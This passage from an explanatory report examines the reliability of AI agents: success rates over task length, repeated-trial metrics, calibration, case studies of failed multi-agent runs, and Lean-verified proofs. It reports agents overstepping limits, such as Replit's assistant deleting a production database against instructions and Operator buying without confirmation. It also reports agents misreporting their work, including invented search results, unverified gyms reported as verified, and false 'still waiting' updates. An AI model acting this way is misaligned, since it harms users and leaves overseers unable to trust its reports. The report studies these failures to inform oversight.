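The length multiples are also doubtful. Measured by human time, tasks of over two hours are at least 24 times as long as tasks of up to five minutes. If DeepSeek V3 had a constant hazard per human minute, its 93% success rate on the short tasks would imply at most 17% on the longest. It actually scored 80%, and all ten models beat the corresponding prediction. The same results therefore show success falling faster than a constant hazard predicts in some comparisons and far more slowly in others, depending on how length is measured.

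Khanal and colleagues blame correlated errors for the decline, since an agent that makes one mistake tends to persist in it. But when each step's reliability is fixed, correlation makes a flawless run more likely, as the shared cause did in the 20-step workflow. If two steps each succeed with probability *p*, and *c* is the covariance between their errors, then

chance that both succeed = p² + c.

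If two steps each succeed 95% of the time, a covariance of 0.02 between them raises the chance that both succeed from 90.25% to 92.25%. Persistence would lower success if it stopped the agent from fixing mistakes it otherwise would have, but it would do so by lowering the effective reliability of the steps.

As further evidence of correlation, the researchers report that a larger share of runs on long tasks end before the agent completes the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rises from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. But an earlier failure can't explain these runs, because no subtask comes before the first. A likelier reason is that the first subtask is harder in long tasks than in short ones.

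The paper recommends splitting long tasks into short segments and restarting the agent for each. It estimates that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 80% to 93%, its rate on short tasks. That estimate holds if someone checks and repairs each segment before the next begins. If the segments must all succeed unattended, the success rate is 86% for two segments and 74% for four, which is below the 80% for the undivided task.

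### Falling across tasks, rising within a run

Hamilton's results seem to contradict Mittal's, in which agents did worse towards the end of a run. Hamilton suggests that models do not accumulate errors as they go and even get better with time. But each of his data points records only whether an agent passed a whole task of a certain length, and the one-hour tasks are different tasks from the eight-hour ones. A curve through those points shows how success changes from shorter tasks to longer ones, which can differ from how risk changes between the first hour of a task and its eighth.

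A mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to separate the two. Suppose that half the tasks at every length are hard for the agent, with a 50% horizon of one hour, and half are easy, with a 50% horizon of 64 hours. Suppose also that the hazard rises during every run, with a *k* of 1.2. Across the whole suite, the agent then succeeds at these rates:

| Task length | Success across the suite | Prediction from the one-hour rate with a constant hazard |
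|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 75% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 44% | 1% |

Fitting a single curve to the middle column would show a falling hazard, although the hazard rises in every run. Nearly all the hard tasks have failed by four hours, so the longer ones add few new failures. Ord had noted in a footnote to his first paper that mixing tasks of different difficulty could have this effect even if every task had a constant hazard.

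METR's results suggest that average success rates do mix tasks an agent reliably passes with tasks it reliably fails. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of passing each task on each attempt, six attempts would have given the same result every time on only about 3% of the tasks.

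Noise in the human times probably adds to the effect. If METR wrongly times a one-hour task at four hours, the agent's success on it makes four-hour tasks look easier than they are. Mistakes in the other direction make short tasks look harder. Both errors flatten the curve and lower *k*, which fits METR's finding that noise lowers its 80% horizons. There is therefore good evidence that the hazard falls across METR's suite, but only weak evidence that it falls within a single run.

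The work itself can also change during a run. An agent that repairs a database may spend its first hour reading files, where few mistakes are fatal, and its last ten minutes changing live records. Its hazard would rise at the end even if its skill stayed the same. In another job, the riskiest step may come first, when the agent interprets a vague request. On METR's evidence, an hour without visible trouble is not a reason to stop supervising an agent. To learn when to check on it, a supervisor has to record when the first unrepaired error occurs in many runs of the same kind of job.

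### Length as a stand-in for difficulty

These measurements use human time to gauge how hard a task is for an agent, which METR itself calls a very imperfect proxy. Some tasks take people a long time only because they involve a lot of reading or typing. In the tests by Khanal and colleagues, document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. On a scale that gives credit for partly finished work, the average software score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the document processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

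Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each METR task was for AI models separately from how long it took people. Difficulty generally rises with human time, but it hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curve, which allows for this flat stretch, predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope logistic curve did.

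Someone delegating a particular job knows more about it than its length. GPT-5's success rate of about 50% on two-hour tasks was accurate as an average, but its observed rate was either 0% or 100% on two thirds of those tasks. If a firm could recognise the third that GPT-5 always passed, it might delegate them long before the 50% horizon suggested it was safe. Recognising them would take more evidence than METR's runs provide, because an agent that succeeds on a task 61% of the time has a one in 20 chance of passing it six times in a row.

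## Repeated trials: whether an agent that succeeds once succeeds every time

In METR's tests, GPT-5 passed some two-hour tasks on all six attempts and failed others on all six, but that is too few attempts to distinguish reliable success from luck. Other researchers have built tests that give an agent the same task many times, restore the starting conditions before each attempt, and count the successes.

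### Counting repeated successes

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks four times each:

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| B | pass | fail | pass | pass | 3 |
| C | fail | fail | pass | fail | 1 |
| D | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

The agent passes 8 of 16 attempts, so its average success rate (pass@1) is 50%. It passes only task A on all four attempts, so pass^4 is 25%. It passes three of the four tasks at least once, so pass@4 is 75%.

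The same record gives figures for a smaller *k*. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the record are all successes is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. For task B and *k* = 2, this is 3/6. Averaging over the four tasks gives a pass^2 of 37.5%. The chance of at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which gives a pass@2 of 62.5%.

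Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 in τ-bench, their customer-service benchmark. OpenAI researchers had used the other measure, pass@k, in 2021 to evaluate models that write code, where a program can often test each attempt and keep one that works. That measure describes an agent whose failures someone can detect and discard. Pass^k is the relevant measure for an agent that nobody checks.

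### Twenty attempts at 507 workflows

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business workflows, with 20 attempts at each. The test, Thinkingbox, simulates an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of an online bank and a consultancy. The researchers modelled the tasks on confidential records of real support cases but invented all the names and data. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer or employee, and a program checks the final database. The simulated person reveals some facts only if the agent asks.

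An attempt fails if any change to the database is missing, wrong or extra. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message.

| Model | Average success rate | Passed all 20 times | Mixed results | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 65.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 25.4% | 29.0% |
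| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 80.5% | 6.1% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra passed 231 tasks all 20 times and Kimi only 68. (Li and colleagues print a pass^20 of 46.9% for Astra and 17.6% for Kimi. They raise each task's pass rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes counts as 36% of a pass. The table counts only tasks with 20 successes.)

If every attempt by Opus 5 had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would pass all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of the tasks. It actually passed all 20 on 47.5%, because its failures cluster on particular tasks. Broken tasks can't explain most of this clustering. Kimi passed all but 31 of the tasks at least once, so an agent can solve at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed.

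If Astra succeeds on its first attempt at a randomly chosen task, it has about a 94% chance of succeeding on the next attempt and a 78% chance of succeeding on all 19 other attempts. For Kimi, the chances are about 77% and 23%. A single success is therefore much stronger evidence of reliability for Astra than for Kimi, although their average success rates differ by only one percentage point.

Kimi has an advantage if a firm can check the results and discard the wrong ones. It passed 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 71% for Astra. But the researchers restored the database before every attempt. In a live business, a failed attempt might already have refunded the wrong order, so the firm would have to run the attempts on a copy of its records and apply only the one that passed the check.

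Even 20 successes in a row on a task leave some doubt about whether an agent will succeed every time. An agent with an 86% chance of success on each attempt would still succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

### Recognising a failure in advance

All of these figures describe exact repeats of the same request. A firm mostly receives new requests, so it can use the clustering only if it can tell what a new request has in common with requests the agent has failed before.

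Pass rates differ by type of business. Opus 5 passed 81% of attempts on retail tasks but 50% on hotel bookings. The older Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% on retail and 8% on car insurance. But most of the hard tasks for Opus 5 are in the same type of business as easy ones, and the type of business accounts for only about 5% of the variation in its pass rates between tasks, according to a calculation from the paper's standard errors.

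Other models' results may predict an agent's weaknesses better than its own forecast does. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models to predict their scores on different kinds of questions about images. When two kinds were compared, a model's predictions correctly identified the one it would do worse on in only 52% to 68% of pairs, depending on the examples in the prompt. The average score of the other models did so in 94%. The paper tested single questions, not business workflows, but a firm could cheaply try the same approach by recording which requests other agents have failed.

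Failures are also hard to spot afterwards. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally after using a tool that changes records. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. A supervisor who looked only for crashes would miss most of these failures. In 43% of the failed attempts, the agent left changes that the task did not call for.

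The full log is more informative. In one failed attempt, a newly promoted bank employee asked for permission to edit records in an internal system. The agent had looked up the bank's policy, which was to treat a change of access level as a new request, but it tried to grant the permission directly. The system refused because the employee already had read access, and the agent never recovered. Li and colleagues found an unrecovered tool error, failed precondition or unsuccessful search in 97% of Astra's failures. But an alarm at every tool error would interrupt many successful attempts, because Astra's attempts contain about two tool errors on average.

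Some failures follow a clear pattern that appears only once the work is under way. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 97 tasks, most of them in industrial quality control, where an engineer must, for example, confirm that a gauge is accurate before analysing its measurements. It included versions of the same step in which the data either allowed the next analysis or ruled it out. Agents chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. Each agent attempted every task three times and, depending on the agent, completed 23% to 37% of tasks at least once and 10% to 29% all three times.

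A manager could not sort these tasks beforehand, because the reason to stop appears only in an intermediate result. A program could still intervene at that point, since in 174 errors the agent had correctly recorded the failed check before it ran the forbidden analysis. Telling agents that they may stop was less effective. This raised Astra's accuracy from 23% to 79% at points where it should stop, but lowered its accuracy from 82% to 67% where it should continue.

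Marking in this test is strict, since running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent omits the result from its report. Human experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where they should have stopped. That failure rate is much lower than the 19% accuracy suggests, but still too high for unattended work.

### Confidence as a warning

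A firm could also send a person the cases an agent is least sure of, as Chatrath and colleagues did with clinical audits. How well this works depends on the agent's calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it succeeds at 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates successes from failures. Researchers measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure.

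An agent's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without helping anyone predict which tasks it will fail, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the erratic refund agent, which fails on a random tenth of requests, reports 90% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use its ratings to choose which requests to review. Now suppose the patterned agent, which fails on every gift-card order, reports 55% confidence on those orders and 60% on all others. It is badly calibrated, but the shop could prevent every wrong refund by reviewing only the requests rated below 58%.

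Many studies combine the two properties in a Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. The erratic agent scores better than the patterned agent, 0.09 to 0.17, even though its ratings are useless for deciding what to delegate. Recalibration would fix the patterned agent's score, but no adjustment would make the erratic agent's ratings useful.

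Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 research tasks from GAIA and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench, and rated their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

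When a firm decides how much work to leave unattended, the lack of progress in discrimination matters more than the gain in calibration. The firm can use a well-calibrated agent's ratings to estimate roughly how many failures to expect, but it could also learn that from a test. To choose which cases to hold back, it needs discrimination, meaning ratings that separate likely failures from likely successes. The ratings also came after the agents had finished. If an agent pays a refund and then reports doubt, the warning comes too late unless the firm delays the payment until it has read the rating.

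### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues also ran every task five times under the same conditions. They repeated the tests with five rewordings of each instruction, with a 20% chance of injected faults such as a failed tool call, and with altered data formats. Their overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness to these changes, and predictability (measured by the Brier score).

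Over 24 months of releases, this score rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Most models handled the faults and format changes well, but many were still sensitive to rewording, so an agent might recover from a broken connection and then fail because a customer phrased a request differently.

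Part of the flat trend comes from how the score works. Scores for handling faults and format changes were already near their maximum, so they had little room to improve. Two thirds of the consistency score depends on whether the agent repeats the same actions and uses similar amounts of time and money. These measures are useful to an auditor or a budget holder, but an agent that reaches the right result by a different route each time has not failed.

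The remaining third measures whether results repeat. For a task with pass rate *p*, the score is

(2p − 1)².

This is 1 if the agent always passes, 0 if it passes half the time, and 1 again if it always fails. The formula separates consistency from capability, as Rabanser and colleagues intended, but it can also give a high score to an agent that almost always fails. In Thinkingbox, MiniMax-M2.5 failed every trial on 504 of the 507 tasks. By this formula its consistency would be above 99%, compared with about 86% for Astra and 51% for Kimi.

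The formula can also give a better model a lower consistency score. If the old model always failed a task and the new one passes half the time, the old model scores 1 for consistency on that task and the new one scores 0. This may help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest a different reason, that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. A consistency score is safest to read alongside pass^k, which gives no credit for repeated failure.

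Inconsistency on this scale does not appear in very short tasks. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 requests that each need only the right tool calls, with no conversation. Each request was run ten times with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to zero. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the requests passed in some runs and failed in others.

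Harmless changes, such as adding labels around a request, left each model's average within about two percentage points. They altered which requests the model passed, but the published spread implies that any two wordings gave different results on at most about 4% of requests.

Rabanser and colleagues also used a temperature of zero wherever the model allowed it, and still saw low consistency. Their tasks take many turns, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for most models, and their simulated customer worded its replies differently each time. A shop's real customers also vary their wording, so their trials may be closer to real use than exact reruns.

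### Whether capability brings reliability with it

Unless their accuracy is close to 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency as much as the patterned and erratic refund agents do. One objection to measuring consistency separately is that developers could concentrate on raising average success, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that greater capability ensures reliability only as accuracy approaches 100%. Current agents are far from that on realistic work, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

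How close to 100% the average must come depends on how many successes in a row the work requires. For a given average, pass^20 is lowest when every task is equally risky and highest when the agent either always passes a task or always fails it:

| Average success rate | Lowest possible pass^20 | Highest possible pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.002% | 58% |
| 90% | 12% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% |
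| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% |

An average success rate of 58%, which Astra and Kimi both have, is almost no guide to consistency, except that consistency can't exceed 58%. An average of 99.9% would be enough to judge consistency for most purposes. The objection therefore holds for agents with averages that high, but nobody has yet built one for this kind of work.

The Thinkingbox results give it some support across model generations. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the average success rate rose from 32% to 67%, and the share of tasks passed all 20 times rose from 14% to 48%. From OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, however, the average fell by seven percentage points while the share of tasks passed all 20 times rose from 25% to 46%. A firm choosing between those two OpenAI models by average success would pick GPT-5.4, which is far less consistent.

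Very easy questions make it possible to test consistency at higher average accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find simple, in families of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five scored 81% to 92%, averaging 86%.

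So even a 97% average left a considerable gap. The researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, which probably makes failures more common than in everyday use. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a firm could send work that depends on pictures to a person and trust the models further with text. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

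### What faulty tests do to these figures

Errors in a test affect the measures in different ways. Suppose a perfect agent attempts every task 20 times:

| Fault in the test | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% of tasks have a wrong answer key | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5% of tasks pass or fail a correct result at random | 97.5% | 95% | 100% |
| 1% of all attempts crash | 99% | 82% | 100% |

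A wrong answer key lowers all three figures equally and makes the agent's failures look systematic. Random crashes barely change the average but sharply lower pass^20, because a single crash in 20 attempts makes the whole task count as failed. Li and colleagues count crashes and connection errors as failures, so their figures for repeated success may be somewhat too low. A customer would also count a crash as a failure, but a firm can often fix the connection without changing the agent.

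When Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty τ-bench tasks, calibration improved along with accuracy. An agent that solves a task correctly and says it is confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which fits the table, since an agent graded against a wrong key fails every time.

Simulated customers can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the simulated customers' replies for claims that contradicted the task or had no basis in it. The models flagged 6.3% of the replies, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they sampled. The models flagged 1.7% of replies in conversations with Opus 5 and 10.4% in those with GPT-5.4, so customer errors may explain some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency. A tester would have to read the failed attempts to find out, especially on tasks that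 an agent nearly always passes, because one faulty conversation in 20 is enough to remove a task from the count of tasks passed every time.

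## Case reports: long runs that failed and long runs that succeeded

Reading a failed run from start to finish can show how it went wrong, which a pass rate can't. Wang and colleagues had Claude do this for 95 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, Claude picked out the earliest fault that affected the final result.

### Early faults and late symptoms

In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, but the failure usually became visible only after roughly another two thirds of the run. In 42% of all 95 runs, an agent made a wrong decision although it had the information it needed. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran.

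If the risk of a fault were small and the same at every step, the median fault would fall near the middle of the run. A median of 18% suggests that the beginning is the riskiest part, but two features of the data weaken this inference. First, many of the runs were short. In one system, which supplied 59 of the 95 runs, the median run had nine steps, so 18% of the way through is the second step. Second, a fault can lengthen a run. If an agent keeps repeating steps after a mistake, the mistake falls earlier as a share of the run.

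People had already marked the decisive mistake in each of these 88 runs, which gives a partial check on Claude's reading. Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of runs. Where Claude placed the mistake earlier, the plan usually contained a wrong assumption that the agent later acted on at the step people had marked.

The evidence that agents failed to act on was often available to them. In 41 runs, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

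An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back.

The choice of runs nearly guarantees that last result, because Wang and colleagues studied only runs that failed, and a response that removed the error completely would usually have saved the run. The records still contain some successful repairs. In 11 runs, Claude placed the fault later than people had. In most of these, people had marked a real error that the agents later fixed, and a different fault caused the failure.

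The study has other limits. Its two collections date from 2025, so its agents are older than those in use now. Wang and colleagues had no second set of human readings to compare with Claude's. The tasks were questions and programming jobs in closed test environments, and in 92 of the runs no agent changed anything in a shared system.

One finding comes from a text search of all 184 runs in the larger collection and doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. In 26 of the 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In the collection, 21 of those 25 failures are labelled as the fault of an agent other than the coordinator. Better models would not prevent such failures, because they come from the software around the models.

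How a failed run ends also matters for unattended work. The agents delivered a wrong answer in 72 of the 95 failed runs. In the other 23, they gave no answer, which anyone waiting for the result would have noticed.

### Eighty-one turns of waiting

Wang and colleagues' main example comes from a test in a simulated software company and is not one of the 95 runs. The agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

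The agent was logged into the chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory for Alex. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

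Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside its own memory. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

A rule that ended the run after ten turns without progress would have saved most of the waiting, but the account would still have had the wrong name. Returning the agent to an earlier state wouldn't have fixed that either, because the name is stored in the company's system. Logging the agent in without administrator rights would have prevented the change.

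### Actions that nobody approved

Agents have also failed outside simulations, where mistakes can do real harm. In July 2025, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database (one that holds live data), although its instructions forbade this. Rabanser and colleagues mention this incident and another in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without its user's confirmation. They note that internal assessments had judged both agents capable.

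The two kinds of damage differ in how easily people can notice and undo them. An unwanted purchase appears on a bill, and the buyer can often return the goods. People who use a database every day will soon notice that it is gone, but they can restore it only from a copy the agent couldn't delete, and they may lose anything entered since that copy was made.

Both agents could take the harmful action without anyone's approval. A read-only login prevents an agent from deleting data even if the agent ignores instructions not to.

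Such rare events barely change an average success rate, and even a score designed to measure safety can fail to show how severe they are. Rabanser and colleagues multiply how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for the most serious kind. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks and one that commits the most serious kind in 1% would both score 0.99. Aviation has a separate limit for the worst outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

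### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 parts

In three mathematics projects in 2026, AI agents made many mistakes but still produced very long pieces of correct work. All three projects used Lean, a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents write a version of the proof in Lean. The agents finished in 11 days, and their proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

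The final result depends on all 29,511 theorems, which makes the proof a series system. If nobody had checked the theorems and each had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of all being right would have been about one in seven trillion. An even chance would have required the agents to make an error in no more than about one theorem in 43,000.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me keeps a map of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent proves one statement by assuming the statements it directly depends on, and other agents prove those. Dozens of agents could work in parallel, and the map replaced each agent's own memory of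 what remained to be proved.

Lean rejected any proof with a gap or an ambiguity. One file failed because the library it used had two different things called Gamma. A false statement could waste far more time, since an agent might spend days trying to prove it. So agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and they caught several false ones.

These reviews were unreliable too. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, an agent admitted on the last day that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, after another agent objected, a reviewer rechecked a second lemma it had approved and found it was also false.

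Unlike the agents in the failed runs, the agents in the successful runs acted on contrary evidence when they found it. But Claude itself chose most of the published excerpts, so they may make the agents look better than a random sample would.

The agents were also poor at estimating how long their work would take. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes.

People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally set priorities, for example "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". They wrote no other mathematics or Lean code during the run. But the agents followed a published proof and built on Mathlib, an existing library, so people had done much of the work beforehand.

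When the platform marked the theorem as proved on 17 August, one agent advised the team to describe it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". This caution was justified because Prove2Me checks each theorem separately, so two theorems could in principle each pass by assuming the other. The team recompiled every theorem outside the platform, then built them all as one project that would fail if the proof relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Two outside checking programs also accepted the proof.

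### When the published proof is wrong

The second project covered the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines.

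The agents started from a blueprint, which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) presents as a map of the proof. Axiom divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language article *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

The strict checking in this project also exposed human mistakes. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing conditions, but 34 were more substantial. The worst was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The proof relied on a claim that has a counterexample, so more attempts at the same argument could not have helped. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and proved a new theorem to fill the gap.

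People played a much larger part here than in the Fermat project. Cureton and colleagues list 31 contributors, and staff directed the agents, so the project's 24 days were not a period in which agents worked alone.

A separate project at Tsinghua University has formalised four major theorems from the same classification. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the project's longest single run lasted 9.17 days. The system records failed approaches so that agents don't try them again. When it meets a doubtful passage, it pauses and asks a person.

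### Ten thousand agents looking for a proof

The agents had published proofs to work from for those theorems, but the third project required a new one. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that it can.

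Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account. On 1 September, the company set its model to work on every open Millennium Prize problem (famous problems with a $1 million prize each) and a few others. The agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 10,000 and, citing OpenAI executives, the cost in the "millions of dollars".

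OpenAI's mathematicians chose the problems and directed the agents. Most of the agents could fail, because a search for a proof needs only one line of argument to work. Thousands of failed ideas cost money but don't invalidate the result. Every step of the finished proof must be correct, however, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that this one meets that standard.

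### How unreliable agents can produce a reliable proof

When Lean rejects a proof, the only loss is some computing time. The agent can try again, or another agent can try a different route. Lean also shows which theorem failed, so nobody has to restart the whole project. If only one attempt in four passed, the 29,511 theorems would take about 118,000 attempts, but the finished proof would be as sound as if every first attempt had passed. With such a checker, an agent's average success rate predicts how long the work will take and what it will cost, but not whether the accepted result is right.

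This works only if the checker almost never accepts an error. If one accepted theorem in 10,000 were wrong, about three of the 29,511 would be wrong, and the chance that all were correct would be about 5%. Lean can be this strict because a single part, the kernel, decides whether each proof is valid, so people have to trust that one program instead of 29,511 separate arguments. One of the outside programs that checked the Fermat proof was an independently written version of the kernel, which reduces the risk that a bug in the original let a mistake through.

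The teams in the failed runs also had checkers, but these were often other agents. In 44 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a verification step approved something wrong. Some verifiers accepted an invented fact, others looked at the same information and made the same wrong decision, and a few checked a solution to the wrong task.

Few jobs come with a checker like Lean. For a refund, a program can confirm that the amount matches the order, but not that the bottle arrived broken. The shop could let an agent retry the calculation unattended any number of times, provided the program checked the amount before payment. The shop would still need another safeguard for judging whether the bottle arrived broken.

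### Proving the right statement

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a statement. People have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted.

Checking that the formal statement is the right one is fairly easy for Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is one line about whole numbers, and one of the outside programs compared it with a reference version that uses only Mathlib. A badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof could not weaken that statement, but it could mislead a reader about the intermediate results. The theorems that the project labels with names such as Ribet and Mazur are restricted versions that cover only the cases this proof needs.

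The classification of finite simple groups is harder to state. Besides the simplest families, its list includes 16 more infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, and each needs its own definition. If one of those definitions were wrong, Lean could accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Two classic sources used in the Tsinghua project gave conflicting definitions of the same thing, and the researchers treated faithfulness to the original texts as a separate problem.

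The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the result establishes two of the official problem statements, C and D, by showing that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity. A fluid at rest moves only if something pushes it, so the theorem concerns fluids under an outside force. The official statements allow such a force, but someone who read only that "fluids can blow up" might assume that none was involved.

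Lean doesn't measure whether a proof is useful, either. The holder of a five-year grant to formalise the theorem says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that the result reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The code is also hard to maintain. When Anthropic moved it to a newer version of Lean and its library, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

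A valid proof also doesn't show who deserves credit for its ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems, objected that OpenAI began its effort after information about his work had reached the company. In an account quoted by Willison, OpenAI says that rumours of solved problems inspired the effort. Buckmaster says the company told him that its model had not looked up user data.

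In ordinary work, the job description corresponds to the theorem's statement. If a shop's written policy has the wrong rule for gift cards, a program that checks every refund against that policy would approve every wrong payment made under that rule, however strict the check was.

### What is missing from a collection of cases

A single case can show that something is possible. The Fermat proof shows that agents can complete work with tens of thousands of dependent parts when a strict program checks each one. The Replit deletion shows that an agent can take an action that its instructions forbid. Cases can also reveal mechanisms, such as an agent making a new plan based on the same false belief, which suggest what to monitor or block.

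These case reports can't show how often agents behave in these ways, because people selected the cases for their outcomes. Suppose agents see evidence that they have made an error in 1,000 runs. In 900 they act on it and succeed, and in 100 they ignore it and fail. Someone who read only the failures would see agents ignore the evidence every time, although they did so in only 10% of runs.

Reports of successes, like reports of failures, don't show how often similar runs succeed. OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and announced a solution to one. Anthropic's agents failed at Fermat's Last Theorem before they succeeded. To estimate its chance of success on a similar project, a firm would need a list of every comparable attempt, including unannounced ones. To estimate the risk of an incident like the Replit deletion, it would need to know how many times agents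 had worked with the same permissions and deleted nothing.

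## Agents in use: how much people hand over and when they stop checking

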